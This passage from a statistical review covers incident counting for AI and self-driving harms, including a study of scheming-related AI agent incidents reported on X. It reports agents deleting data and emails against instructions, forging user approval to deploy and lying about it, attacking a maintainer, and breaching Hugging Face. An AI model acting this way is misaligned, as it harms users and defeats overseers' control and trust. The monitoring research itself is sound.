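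The search was still worthwhile because it revealed a failure that the baseline had missed and showed that the background had never been zero. Publicity about a drug's side effects can prompt a similar wave of reports about old cases. Detection can also become harder over time. Matias and Zhang point out that developers have trouble observing incidents that involve their open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If users move to those models, the count could fall while breaches rise.

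### An attempt to correct the counts

Abraham and colleagues tried to remove several of these distortions in their study of deepfakes. They applied three corrections to a set of 296 incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering March 2017 to September 2025.

The first correction is for delay. If only a fifth of a month's incidents have normally surfaced by the time of the analysis, the correction multiplies that month's count by five, the largest factor allowed. This gives the right average but makes the count noisier. Multiplying a Poisson count by 5 multiplies its mean by 5 and its variance by 25, so the variance-to-mean ratio φ rises from 1 to 5. The correction also appears to use the delay until someone publishes a report, rather than the delay until the report enters the database. It covers only the latest four months, but in spring 2026 Atherton was still adding Croatian and Bulgarian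 deepfakes from 2023 and 2024.

The other two corrections, for media attention and exposure, go into a single regression, a formula fitted to the monthly counts:

log(expected count) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃ × media attention + log(exposure)

Here t is time, and a, b₁, b₂ and b₃ are fitted parameters. Media attention is the number of Google searches for "deepfake". Exposure is the index of GitHub stars (bookmarks) for eight deepfake programs, in which each star loses half its weight every 24 months.

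Because deepfake incidents cluster, Abraham and colleagues replaced the Poisson distribution with the negative binomial, which allows extra variation. If μ is the expected count and k is a constant, then

variance = μ + kμ², so φ = 1 + kμ

They set k to 1.5, which makes φ about 11 at 6.5 incidents a month, the average in the later years. Setting k to 0.5 would have made φ 4.3 and the observed counts about 200,000 times as probable. They preferred 1.5 because they thought the lower value left too little structure in the next step.

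That step compares the actual counts with the fitted ones and looks for a lasting change in the difference. A changepoint detector divides the months into stretches with different averages, and a penalty for each extra stretch keeps it from splitting the series too finely. It found a jump in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. Abraham and colleagues concluded that deepfake harm had become "endemic" in that month and had not receded in the 43 months since.

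### How much the GitHub index can support

The date of the jump is uncertain. Shortening the half-life of a star to 6 or 12 months moves it to February 2022. One check that kept the original 24-month half-life puts it in September 2021, and a lower penalty puts the main rise in January 2023. Abraham and colleagues link March 2022 to the release of the popular programs Roop and FaceFusion, but in their list of programs they credit Roop with setting off a surge in 2023.

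The later period stands above the earlier one under many settings, but all those settings rely on the same index, which has problems that changing the half-life cannot reveal. A star records that somebody bookmarked a program once, but not how many fakes that person made, and it leaves out people who use commercial apps. Programs also gain stars when they are in the news, so the index measures some of the same publicity that drives reporting. The eight programs were the most popular ones in December 2025, which probably exaggerates how quickly use grew.

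The index's scale also limits how much of the rise in incidents it can explain. Abraham and colleagues rescaled the index to run from 10 to 100 to make it easier to read. In this regression, the rise that exposure can explain depends on the ratio between two months' index values, so the rescaling limits it to a factor of ten. The average monthly count rose about 28-fold, from 14 incidents in the 60 months before March 2022 to about 280 in the 43 months after. A scale from 1 to 100 would have allowed exposure to account for the whole rise.

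Suppose that exposure grew tenfold, and that this estimate has a typical error of a factor of two. Growth in exposure then leaves a 2.8-fold rise in incidents unexplained, and by the formula for the ceiling, the significance of that rise cannot exceed 1.5 sigma. A five-sigma claim would require knowing the growth in exposure to within a factor of 1.23, and GitHub stars are very unlikely to be that accurate.

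The correction for media attention is just as imprecise. The fit suggests that a typical increase in searches raises the number of incidents by 88%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 15% fall to a fourfold rise. The regression also fits a smooth trend over time to the same incidents and measures the jump as a departure from that trend. A different curve could change the result, as with the 750 GeV bump.

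In the finer division of the series, February to September 2025 had 13.2 incidents a month, the most in the study, but the adjusted level was back near its long-run average because the exposure index had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or the index had merely grown faster than the number of incidents.

Adjusted figures can also look far more precise than the data behind them. Abraham and colleagues compared the three months before TikTok changed its deepfake policy in August 2020 with the three months after, and report that risk fell (p = 0.002 after adjusting for multiple tests). At the rates they give for that period, those six months would contain one or two incidents in total. The exact test would need at least nine incidents, all before the change, to produce a p-value that small.

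### Declaring a phase or declining to answer

Abraham and colleagues do not think statistical models alone can interpret incident counts. When they applied their model to self-driving cars, its results agreed with California's mandatory collision records barely more often than chance. They propose using expert panels instead, much as public-health agencies declared phases of the COVID-19 pandemic from incomplete data. A panel would read the incidents, add what its members know about the technology, and assign each type of harm to one of six phases. The phases are no evidence of harm, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated harm, endemic but mitigated harm, and rare and mitigated harm.

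Abraham and colleagues tried the idea on the database's entries on self-driving cars and picked out three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. They acknowledge that these were changes in deployment rather than in the risk from each car. The trial also does not show whether two separate panels would reach the same verdict. For deepfakes, the six-phase rules gave "endemic and mitigated", but they changed this to "unmitigated" because they knew of no intervention that had brought lasting improvement. The change may be right, but it was not based on the incident count.

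Mengesha and colleagues take the opposite course and build in a way to abstain. Their method compares two periods and asks whether exposure and harm per exposure each rose or fell:

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

The analyst gives a best estimate and a margin of error for each quantity, and a simulation shows how much weight to give each box. If the plausible range for an estimate spans more than a factor of 100, or experts cannot agree on one, the result is "unclassifiable".

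Mengesha and colleagues reached that answer for deepfake investment scams in the United States. The AI Incident Database had 13 matching entries for 2024 and 21 for 2025 (p = 0.11 on the exact test). Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 to 73,000. Nobody knows how many people were exposed to deepfake scams, since most failed attempts go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that exposure grew faster than harm, which would make the trend "mitigating", but they decline to classify it that way formally. Abraham and colleagues had called deepfakes in general "endemic and unmitigated" over the same two years, using GitHub stars as the denominator.

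Abstaining seems the better policy for judging whether a rate has risen, because a guess about exposure can decide the result. But expert reading can find a failure mode. Among the 109 entries in his second batch, Atherton noticed a cluster involving AI agents. In four of them, an agent reportedly destroyed data: a company's live database and its backups, a user's entire hard drive, a folder with 15 years of family photographs, and another company's live database. No title in the previous batch describes such a case. Four cases against none in two equal periods gives p = 0.06, which would not trigger an alarm.

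The descriptions of the four incidents are more informative than the p-value. If requiring a person's approval before any deletion would have prevented all four, they share a failure mode under Li and colleagues' rule. To call that failure mode new, someone would still have to search the older entries for similar deletions as thoroughly as the recent ones.

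## Mandatory reports: what measured exposure adds

California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report each collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and its cars' total mileage each year. Companies that don't comply face penalties. An analyst with both figures can calculate the exposure ratio, τ, instead of guessing it from bookmarks or company spending.

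### News reports against the compulsory record

Abraham and colleagues used the DMV's records to check how well the AI Incident Database tracks real collisions. They report comparing 85 months of data, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74 months. The database recorded zero to four self-driving incidents a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised it only to 0.20.

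This is less damning than it looks, because even an unbiased sample of the collisions would correlate poorly with them. If a database records each collision independently with probability r, and the collisions have dispersion factor φ (variance divided by mean), then

correlation = √(rφ / (rφ + 1 − r))

The database has roughly one entry for every twelve DMV collisions. If each collision were recorded at random with probability r = 1/12, the correlation would be 0.29 for Poisson collisions (φ = 1) and 0.52 for φ = 4. The observed correlation of 0.12 has a 95% range of about −0.1 to 0.3, so it doesn't clearly rule out random recording of Poisson collisions. The database also includes events that the DMV counts don't, such as incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas that a human was supervising.

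Abraham and colleagues also used each source separately to assign every month to one of their six phases of harm. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is (15.3 − 9.7)/(100 − 9.7) = 0.062. The database had no incidents in 54% of months, and the DMV series never entered the phase for months without incidents, so the phases could have matched in at most 46% of months.

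A changepoint detector found five lasting shifts in the DMV series and three in the database. Two dates, February 2021 and November 2024, appeared in both, but these matches may be coincidences. Every date it found is a multiple of five months after January 2019, which suggests that it tested only every fifth month. With about 14 possible dates, two or more would match by chance roughly a quarter of the time.

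The mandatory reports show Cruise's suspension, which the database did not show. The detector found the break when it ran on Cruise's collisions alone. A drop from seven collisions a month to none would exceed seven sigma with six months of data on each side of the break. But Cruise had stopped driving, so the drop shows only that exposure went to zero.

Abraham and colleagues calculated a rate per mile for December 2020 to November 2024, the 48 months with mileage data. The raw count was flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over the whole period, from an average of 1.67. That would be a large improvement if real, but the p-value is 0.27. The calculation also divides the database's incidents, some of them from other states, by miles driven in California. Abraham and colleagues suggest that growing deployment, not growing risk, explains the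 number of incidents. The data are consistent with that but too sparse to establish it. With only 39 incidents, even a rate that halved midway through the miles would typically produce a split of 26 and 13, which is about 1.9 sigma.

### How much the counts really vary

The same records can be used to estimate φ. The database's monthly counts of self-driving incidents, grouped by when the incidents happened, have a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75, so φ is 1.2. Estimates from 128 months of Poisson counts would typically differ from 1 by about 0.13, so this is weak evidence of any clustering.

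It is also weak evidence that collisions themselves don't cluster. If the true φ were 4 and a database recorded one collision in twelve at random, the φ in the database would be only 1.25, by the formula for under-reporting in the section on experiments.

Pan and colleagues measured φ in a record with far less under-reporting. California also requires companies to report disengagements, in which a test car leaves autonomous mode, often because the human driver takes over. Most disengagements are not incidents, but companies record them along with the miles driven. For each company, Pan and colleagues fitted the model

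expected disengagements in month t = miles in month t × exp(α + βt)

where β is the monthly change in the logarithm of the rate per mile. They then estimated φ from the scatter around the fitted curve:

φ = sum of [(observed − expected)² / expected] / (number of months − 2)

The analysis dates from 2026, but the disengagements took place between December 2017 and November 2019. The last two columns of the table show how many standard errors β is from zero.

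| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | φ | Monthly change in rate | Assuming Poisson | Corrected for φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 | −2.1% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 | −7.0% | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −13.6% | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +0.8% | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Adjusting for mileage alone changes how the companies rank. Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, while Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements and the highest rate.

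Poisson counts over 24 months would usually give a φ between 0.5 and 1.7. Cruise and Zoox fall within that range, but Waymo and Pony AI do not. Waymo's β is −0.021 with a Poisson standard error of 0.011, so it is 1.9 standard errors below zero. The quasi-Poisson correction multiplies the standard error by √φ. Waymo's φ is 2.03, so its standard error rises to 0.016, and β is then only 1.3 standard errors below zero. The one-sided p-value rises from about 0.03 to 0.10. The corrected 95% range for the change in Waymo's rate over the two years runs from a 70% fall to a 27% rise. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should keep monitoring rather than report progress.

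The correction gives the right standard error when the variance is proportional to the mean and the months are independent. It doesn't change the estimate of β or explain why the counts vary so much. Pan and colleagues mention clustering within months and changes in the fleet or routes as possible reasons. For example, if a company moved its cars to busier streets for part of the period, a better measure of exposure would explain the extra variation, while widening the margin of error would leave it unexplained.

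The correction can also hide a new failure mode. Suppose a fleet averages 8 disengagements a month for 21 months, and a faulty release raises the average to 20 for the other three. The Li and Ma formula gives 5.6 sigma for those three months. But if the analyst estimates φ from all 24 months, the fault raises φ to about 2.7, and dividing by √2.7 reduces the significance to 3.4 sigma. Estimating φ from months outside the period under test is better, provided there are enough of them to include the usual bad months.

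### When the reporting rule changes

The national record of self-driving crashes comes from an order that NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, first issued in 2021. The order requires named companies to report a crash if an automated system was in use within the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA publishes the reports, but its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to say how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel.

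Even when reporting is mandatory, the count depends on which crashes companies learn about. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on owners to call, and installing the equipment could make a carmaker's count jump even if crashes did not increase. This matters most for driver-assistance systems in privately owned cars, because robotaxi companies usually know when one of their vehicles has crashed.

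Mengesha and colleagues combined NHTSA's count with mileage figures. Incidents rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. By the Li and Ma formula, that would be a 12-sigma rise if exposure had not changed. But the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles, which implies that mileage more than tripled. At the 2024 rate, 2025 would have had about 1,780 incidents. With τ set to 0.30 to reflect the mileage, the same counts give a 10-sigma fall.

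Safer driving can't explain all of that fall, because NHTSA changed the order on June 16, 2025. Under the new rules, described in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a driverless-car crash that only damages property is reportable in three cases: the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car struck something rather than being struck. The agency wanted fewer reports of stationary cars that other drivers had bumped into. It also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they had different information.

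NHTSA's notice gives no before-and-after count, but other figures suggest that the amendment probably explains only part of the fall in the rate. Assuming that 60% of the year's miles came after the change, the amendment would have had to remove about seven in ten reports after June to explain the whole fall, leaving a rate of about 2.7 per million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counted 648 Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles, or 5.6 per million. The comparison is uncertain because the two rates cover different fleets and rely on different mileage estimates.

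An analyst can avoid the problem by counting only crashes that were reportable both before and after the change, such as those in which an airbag deployed. Some criteria that seem objective, such as towing, are still risky. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was towed. Fleet operators tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Of 2,450 incidents, 1,052 count as severe if any tow qualifies, but only 384 do if the other vehicle must have been towed. The remaining 668 qualify only because the automated car was towed, so a company could greatly change its number of severe crashes by changing how it recovers its cars.

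The same problem can make a failure mode appear where there is none. When a crash counted as severe if any vehicle was towed, reversing crashes made up about ten times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted a crash as severe only if the other vehicle was towed, no severe reversing crashes remained.

NHTSA declined commenters' requests to collect mileage. The agency describes the order as an early-warning system that was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and says it can request mileage during an investigation. For planning purposes, it expects about 5,400 driverless-car crash reports a year, over five times the 2025 count. Without mileage, that growth alone would trigger repeated alarms.

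### Robotaxi crash rates and their comparison groups

Researchers who want a crash rate therefore depend on mileage that companies choose to publish. Jang cites a 2026 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study by Teoh and colleagues, which found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. An earlier study by Kusano and colleagues covered 56.7 million Waymo miles, divided crashes into eleven types, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

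These comparisons require a lot of data cleaning. In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) reports that its study excluded 25% of the unique records because the event was not a crash, happened off public roads, or involved a car under manual control. It judged 78% of the remaining crashes too minor for people to normally report to the police, which left about one record in six. The institute asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location.

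The expected number of crashes also depends on where the miles are driven. The 648 Waymo crashes correspond to rates of 2.9 per million miles in Phoenix, 7.0 in San Francisco, 7.2 in Los Angeles and 10.2 in Austin. If Waymo moved ten million miles of driving from Phoenix to Austin, the expected count would rise by about 73 crashes without any change in the software. These rates are uncertain because the calculation divides recent miles between the cities by each city's share of Waymo's cumulative miles through 2025. In a city where service expanded recently, this probably understates the miles and overstates the rate.

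A comparison with human drivers also does not test for new failure modes, because a fleet could crash far less often than people do and still develop a new fault after an update. The off group for detecting such a fault should be the same fleet running earlier software on similar roads. Some faults would not appear in crash data. For example, a robotaxi that illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anything has not crashed under NHTSA's definition.

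Jang compares crashes without mileage by using how often a car is struck from behind as a proxy for exposure, since that depends mainly on how much the car drives and in what traffic. Among severe rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, while the ratio for human drivers was one to one.

This resembles the physicists' practice of estimating the background from neighbouring masses. If a new fault made cars hit the vehicle in front, strikes would rise relative to the number of times the cars were struck (the off count), and growth in mileage would cancel out. But a fault that made cars brake suddenly would increase the off count and make the fleet look better at avoiding collisions.

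The 2025 amendment would also distort this ratio if an analyst included minor crashes. It ended the reporting requirement for many crashes in which the automated car was struck, but kept it for those in which the automated car struck something. If a fleet had 12 crashes in which its cars did the striking and 100 in which they were struck, and half of those 100 stopped being reportable, the ratio would double. Jang's result avoids this problem because it uses only severe crashes from before the change.

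Particular types of failure can be hard to find in these records. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from the companies' written accounts. The damage location indicated that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model recognised only seven of them. Company staff write the accounts, and Jang found that the model tended to reproduce their framing. Jang therefore used the recorded points of contact for the rear-end comparison.

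### What AI reporting laws collect

Laws for other AI systems apply to far fewer incidents. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 requires reports to national authorities on "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. Article 55 requires reports to the EU's AI Office on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, apply only to a few developers of the most advanced models.

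| Rule | What triggers a report | Is use recorded with it? | Are counts published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV rules | A collision during testing | Yes, in miles | Yes |
| NHTSA crash order | A crash that meets the criteria | No | Yes, monthly |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | No | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a systemic-risk model | No | No duty to publish |
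| SB 53 | Catastrophic-scale harm, a security breach or loss of control | No | Anonymised state summary, yearly from 2027 |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | No | No duty to publish |

An outsider could run the counting test on the DMV's records, and on NHTSA's if they got mileage from another source. None of the AI-specific laws would provide enough data for the test. A yearly summary from California would give at most n_on and n_off, but not τ. The companies could run the test themselves because they log how much people use their systems. Article 72 of the EU law already requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how those systems perform in use, but it does not specify how to analyse them.

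The new duties will also start without a baseline. An EU amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). When the first reports arrive, there will be no off period under the same rules to compare them with, so the test can't be applied. In later years, reports may increase simply because companies are learning what to report.

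High reporting thresholds also keep the counts small. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, discusses the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. California officials said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU law does not require developers to share lessons from such incidents with the rest of the industry. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

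Near misses would make the test more useful, because they are more common than disasters and can reveal the same fault earlier. But none of GovAI's seven main recommendations mentions recording how much the systems are used. Pan and colleagues suggest that a usable record for AI agents would contain a failure definition fixed in advance, the number of failures, exposure in task-hours or tool calls, and the version of the model and tools involved.

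## Reports on social media: the rise in scheming-related incidents

Hardly any laws require anyone to report it when an AI agent deletes the wrong files or misleads its user, but users often complain about it online. For *Scheming in the wild*, Tommy Shaffer Shane, Simon Mylius and Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched the social network X for evidence of AI systems misbehaving. They found 65 separate incidents in the 32 days from October 12, 2025, and 319 in the 32 days to March 12, 2026. They published enough detail for anyone to run the counting test on this rise.

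### From posts to incidents

The search matched posts that named an AI system or company, contained an image or a link to a shared chat, and used a term connected with deception or disobedience ("sabotage", "without permission") or one expressing alarm ("yikes"). Language models then did most of the sorting.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search over five months | 3,391,950 |
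| Posts that a cheap language model judged possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. A system is scheming only if it both acts against the intentions of its user or developer (misalignment) and hides something from human oversight (covertness). "Scheming-related" also covers incidents that involve just one of the two. If an agent openly ignores an instruction not to publish code, the incident is scheming-related but isn't scheming. All 698 incidents are scheming-related, and some did no harm, as when Google's Gemini mistook an ordinary conversation for a test.

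A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot that scheming-related behaviour explains better than an ordinary error does. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, one scored 8, and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer maintainer of the programming library matplotlib after he rejected its code.

Merging duplicates made a large difference, since one event accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. In that event, an agent running on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model operate a user's accounts, deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop. Merging also introduced errors. The researchers split one group of posts about the coding tool Replit into five incidents, although by their own descriptions one post was a round-up and two were later reports of accidents already in the group. The opposite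 error, merging different incidents, is probably more common in the later months, which would understate the rise. The software could merge posts up to 60 days apart if they named the same product and type of action and had loosely similar wording, so it is more likely to merge different incidents when such incidents are frequent.

Two people rated 52 posts to check the scoring. Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, and their agreement with each other was 0.70. However, 52 posts are too few to show how often Claude wrongly accepts a post. If it did so for 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, that would account for 367 of the 895 incidents. But a constant error rate could not have produced the rise, because false incidents would have grown only as fast as the number of screened posts, which increased 1.7 times between the two periods.

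### Chance is not the explanation

The researchers compared the daily counts using two standard tests. The Mann-Whitney test pairs every day in the last period with every day in the first and counts how often the later day had more incidents. The later day had more in about 1,017 of the 1,024 pairs, counting ties as half (p = 5.2 × 10⁻¹²). Welch's t-test divides the difference between the two daily averages by its standard error, estimated from how much the counts vary from day to day. This gave t = 10.29 (p = 8.7 × 10⁻¹³).

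The on/off test agrees. With n_on = 319, n_off = 65 and equal exposure, Z is 13.5. That assumes independent incidents, but the Welch result also reveals how much the daily counts cluster. The averages were 9.97 and 2.03 incidents a day, a difference of 7.94, so the standard error was 7.94/10.29 = 0.771. The square of the standard error is the sum of the two daily variances divided by 32, so

sum of the variances = 32 × 0.771² ≈ 19.0

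If the counts were Poisson, each variance would equal its mean, and the sum would be 12.0. The dispersion factor φ is therefore about 19.0/12.0 = 1.6, which lowers Z from 13.5 to 10.7. The researchers estimated φ as 1.80 from a regression on all 152 days, and that value lowers Z to 10.1.

Daily counts can't reveal slower clustering, such as a viral story that prompts people to post for weeks. But φ for the 32-day totals would have to be about 20 to bring the result down to three sigma.

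The evidence is less secure after accounting for how much people were posting. When the researchers controlled for the volume of screened posts and of negative posts about AI, the upward trend still had p = 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 6.2 sigma. When they refitted the model with a negative binomial distribution to allow for clustering, p rose to 0.006, or 2.7 sigma. They say this confirms that the finding is robust. But dividing 6.2 by √1.8 would have given 4.6 sigma, so the strength of the result depends heavily on the choice of model.

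### How much growth would explain the rise

As with the public databases, the result now depends on how much exposure and reporting probability grew. The next table shows how much of the result remains if their product grew by various amounts.

| Growth in exposure × reporting | Expected incidents in last 32 days | Z | Z with φ = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| 1.3 times, like negative posts about AI | 82 | 11.3 | 9.0 |
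| 1.7 times, like screened posts | 111 | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| 3 times | 195 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 4 times | 260 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4.9 times | 319 | 0 | 0 |

The study's main benchmark is screened posts. If the combined growth factor for exposure and reporting was 2.9 times that for screened posts, there is no excess of incidents left to explain. That could happen if, on top of the growth in screened posts, the use of agents doubled and users became 43% more likely to post evidence of a failure.

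The number of screened posts is a weak measure of exposure because it reflects how often people discuss AI misbehaviour, which could grow faster or slower than the use of agents. If agents started misbehaving more often, people would also discuss it more, so dividing incidents by the number of screened posts would remove part of the real increase.

Direct figures on agent use in those months are hard to find. Trout and colleagues' spending figure, a rise of over 300% during 2025, implies growth of about 1.6 times over the four months between the midpoints of the two periods. Growth at that pace would explain only a small part of the rise in incidents. However, the figure covers companies' spending on all uses of the most advanced AI, and agents may have spread much faster among the software developers and enthusiasts who post on X.

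The researchers list the products released during the study. Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenClaw came out in November 2025, and GPT-5.2-Codex came out in December. They were followed in February 2026 by GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had a feature for running teams of agents. Much of the rise in incidents came late. There were 314 incidents in the 88 days between the two periods, or 3.6 a day, whereas steady exponential growth would have produced about 415. The late rise is consistent with the February releases, but also with the publicity that month about the matplotlib and email cases. There were so many launches in five months that some would have come shortly before a rise whenever it happened.

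The counting test also has no baseline for incidents that only OpenClaw could cause. OpenClaw came out in November, so hardly anyone could have posted about its failures in the first period, and τ is close to zero for these incidents.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in reporting, and a greater propensity to scheme as possible causes. They don't claim to have settled the cause, and they acknowledge that their method can't reliably track changes in that propensity. More posts would not help, because of the ceiling described in the theory section. If the 1.7-fold estimate is typically off by a factor of 1.5, the significance of the remaining 2.9-fold rise can't exceed 2.6 sigma. A five-sigma claim would require an estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.23.

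### The record in July

The Centre continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, an unsigned digest, puts the July count at 306, up 93.67% from June, which implies 158 cases in June.

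If those figures are right and the method had not changed, the on/off test gives 6.6 sigma for July against June, or 5.2 after correcting for φ = 1.6. But 306 incidents in 31 days is 9.9 a day, and the study had already found 10.0 a day in February and March. July's rate was nearly double June's but no higher than the rate in February and March, so whether it counts as a rise depends on the baseline. July may still have had the most incidents of any calendar month.

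| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| October 12 – November 12, 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| November 13 – February 8 | 314 | 3.6 |
| February 9 – March 12, 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| March 13 – May 31 | about 502 | 6.3 |
| June | 158 | 5.3 |
| July | 306 | 9.9 |

The spring figure is the total of 1,664 in the Daily News digest minus the counts for the other periods, assuming that the total runs to the end of July. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) instead gives more than 1,600 for 2026 alone, which would put the spring rate at about nine a day and most of the decline in June.

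On either reading, the count roughly halved between March and June. Agent use probably did not halve over the same period, so either agents misbehaved less often per task, or users posted a smaller share of the incidents, perhaps because disobedient agents were no longer a novelty. If posting habits can change that much in three months, τ could plausibly be off by a factor of 1.5.

Publicity could have raised the July count again. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology on August 6, describes several cases that had surfaced in the preceding weeks, including the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Posts about one famous case should merge into a single incident, but the coverage may have led other users to post about their own agents. An 87% increase in the daily rate of posting about such failures would explain the whole rise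 from June to July.

### Early warning or a collection of anecdotes

The Centre's researchers propose using the count as an early warning, alongside other evidence. Posts can reveal a problem within minutes, while the EU's AI Act gives companies 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident. The method needs no cooperation from AI companies, and it finds failures that rarely make the news. The Observatory counted 464 incidents in June and July, while Atherton added 148 incidents of all kinds to the AI Incident Database over three months. The OECD's news-based monitor has one entry for the original study of nearly 700 cases, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), and another for the July surge, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*.

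This argument is persuasive for a system meant to show people where to look. An investigator can open the posts behind a spike, contact the users and perhaps reproduce the failure. Checking a spike caused by publicity wastes some time, but these checks may also uncover a real failure months before any database would have recorded it.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) argued that research on AI scheming relied too much on anecdotes. The Centre's researchers respond that their cases arose in ordinary use rather than in contrived experiments. That answers the complaint about artificial tests, but a post on X is still an anecdote, and nobody knows how many similar tasks went well.

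Some of the anecdotes are also ambiguous. In several, the evidence for a hidden motive includes the system's own confession after the user confronted it. One agent "admitted" to recommending a design because it would keep the agent in control. Language models often agree with accusations, so this is poor evidence of the agent's motive. The researchers give a similar warning about incidents that rest on a model's written reasoning. They also say that limited ability may explain the worst losses in their data better than deliberate scheming does.

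Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects that calling agents "rogue" attributes human qualities to software and obscures the real issues. He was writing about agents that had escaped from test environments, but the objection applies at least as well to a count that treats openly disobeying an instruction as related to scheming. The label doesn't change the harm to a user who lost files, but it matters more when choosing a remedy, because an agent that misunderstood "clear the cache" needs a different fix from one that concealed what it was doing.

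### Looking for a new failure mode

Suppose the Observatory records ten incidents a day with φ = 1.6. An average week then has 70 incidents, with a standard deviation of about 10.6, so a three-sigma alarm requires about 102. A new failure mode that produced five posts a week would be undetectable in that total, though someone reading the posts might recognise it within days.

The study's scoring prompt has Claude rate each post from "none" to "very high" as an "unknown unknown", depending on how familiar AI safety researchers already are with that type of behaviour. A monthly count of the high ratings would be more useful here than the total. However, the rating measures novelty to researchers, whereas Li and colleagues ask whether existing mitigations would address the failure. A familiar behaviour, such as deleting files, can have a new cause that needs a new fix.

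One candidate for a new failure mode appears in the July reports. According to Daily News, agents had fabricated their users' consent and imitated their writing style to issue destructive commands. But the study's 698 incidents included a similar case, in which Claude wrote itself a message approving the deployment of a website, ending with "Please deploy", and then claimed that the user had sent it. If a check that accepts approval only from the user's own input would have stopped both, they are the same failure mode, and it was present by March.

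Forged approvals could still have become more common. As with the comparison between model versions, an analyst can test this without knowing τ, by using the other incidents on X as the baseline. Suppose June had 2 forged approvals and July had 20. July had 306 of the two months' 464 incidents, so if nothing specific to forged approvals had changed, each one had a 66% chance of falling in July. The probability of 20 or more of the 22 falling in July is 0.008. Correcting for the 18 or so types of action that the merging software distinguished raises the p-value to about 0.14, so even a tenfold increase would need confirmation from August's data. A viral story about forged approvals would also invalidate the comparison, because users would look for that failure in particular.

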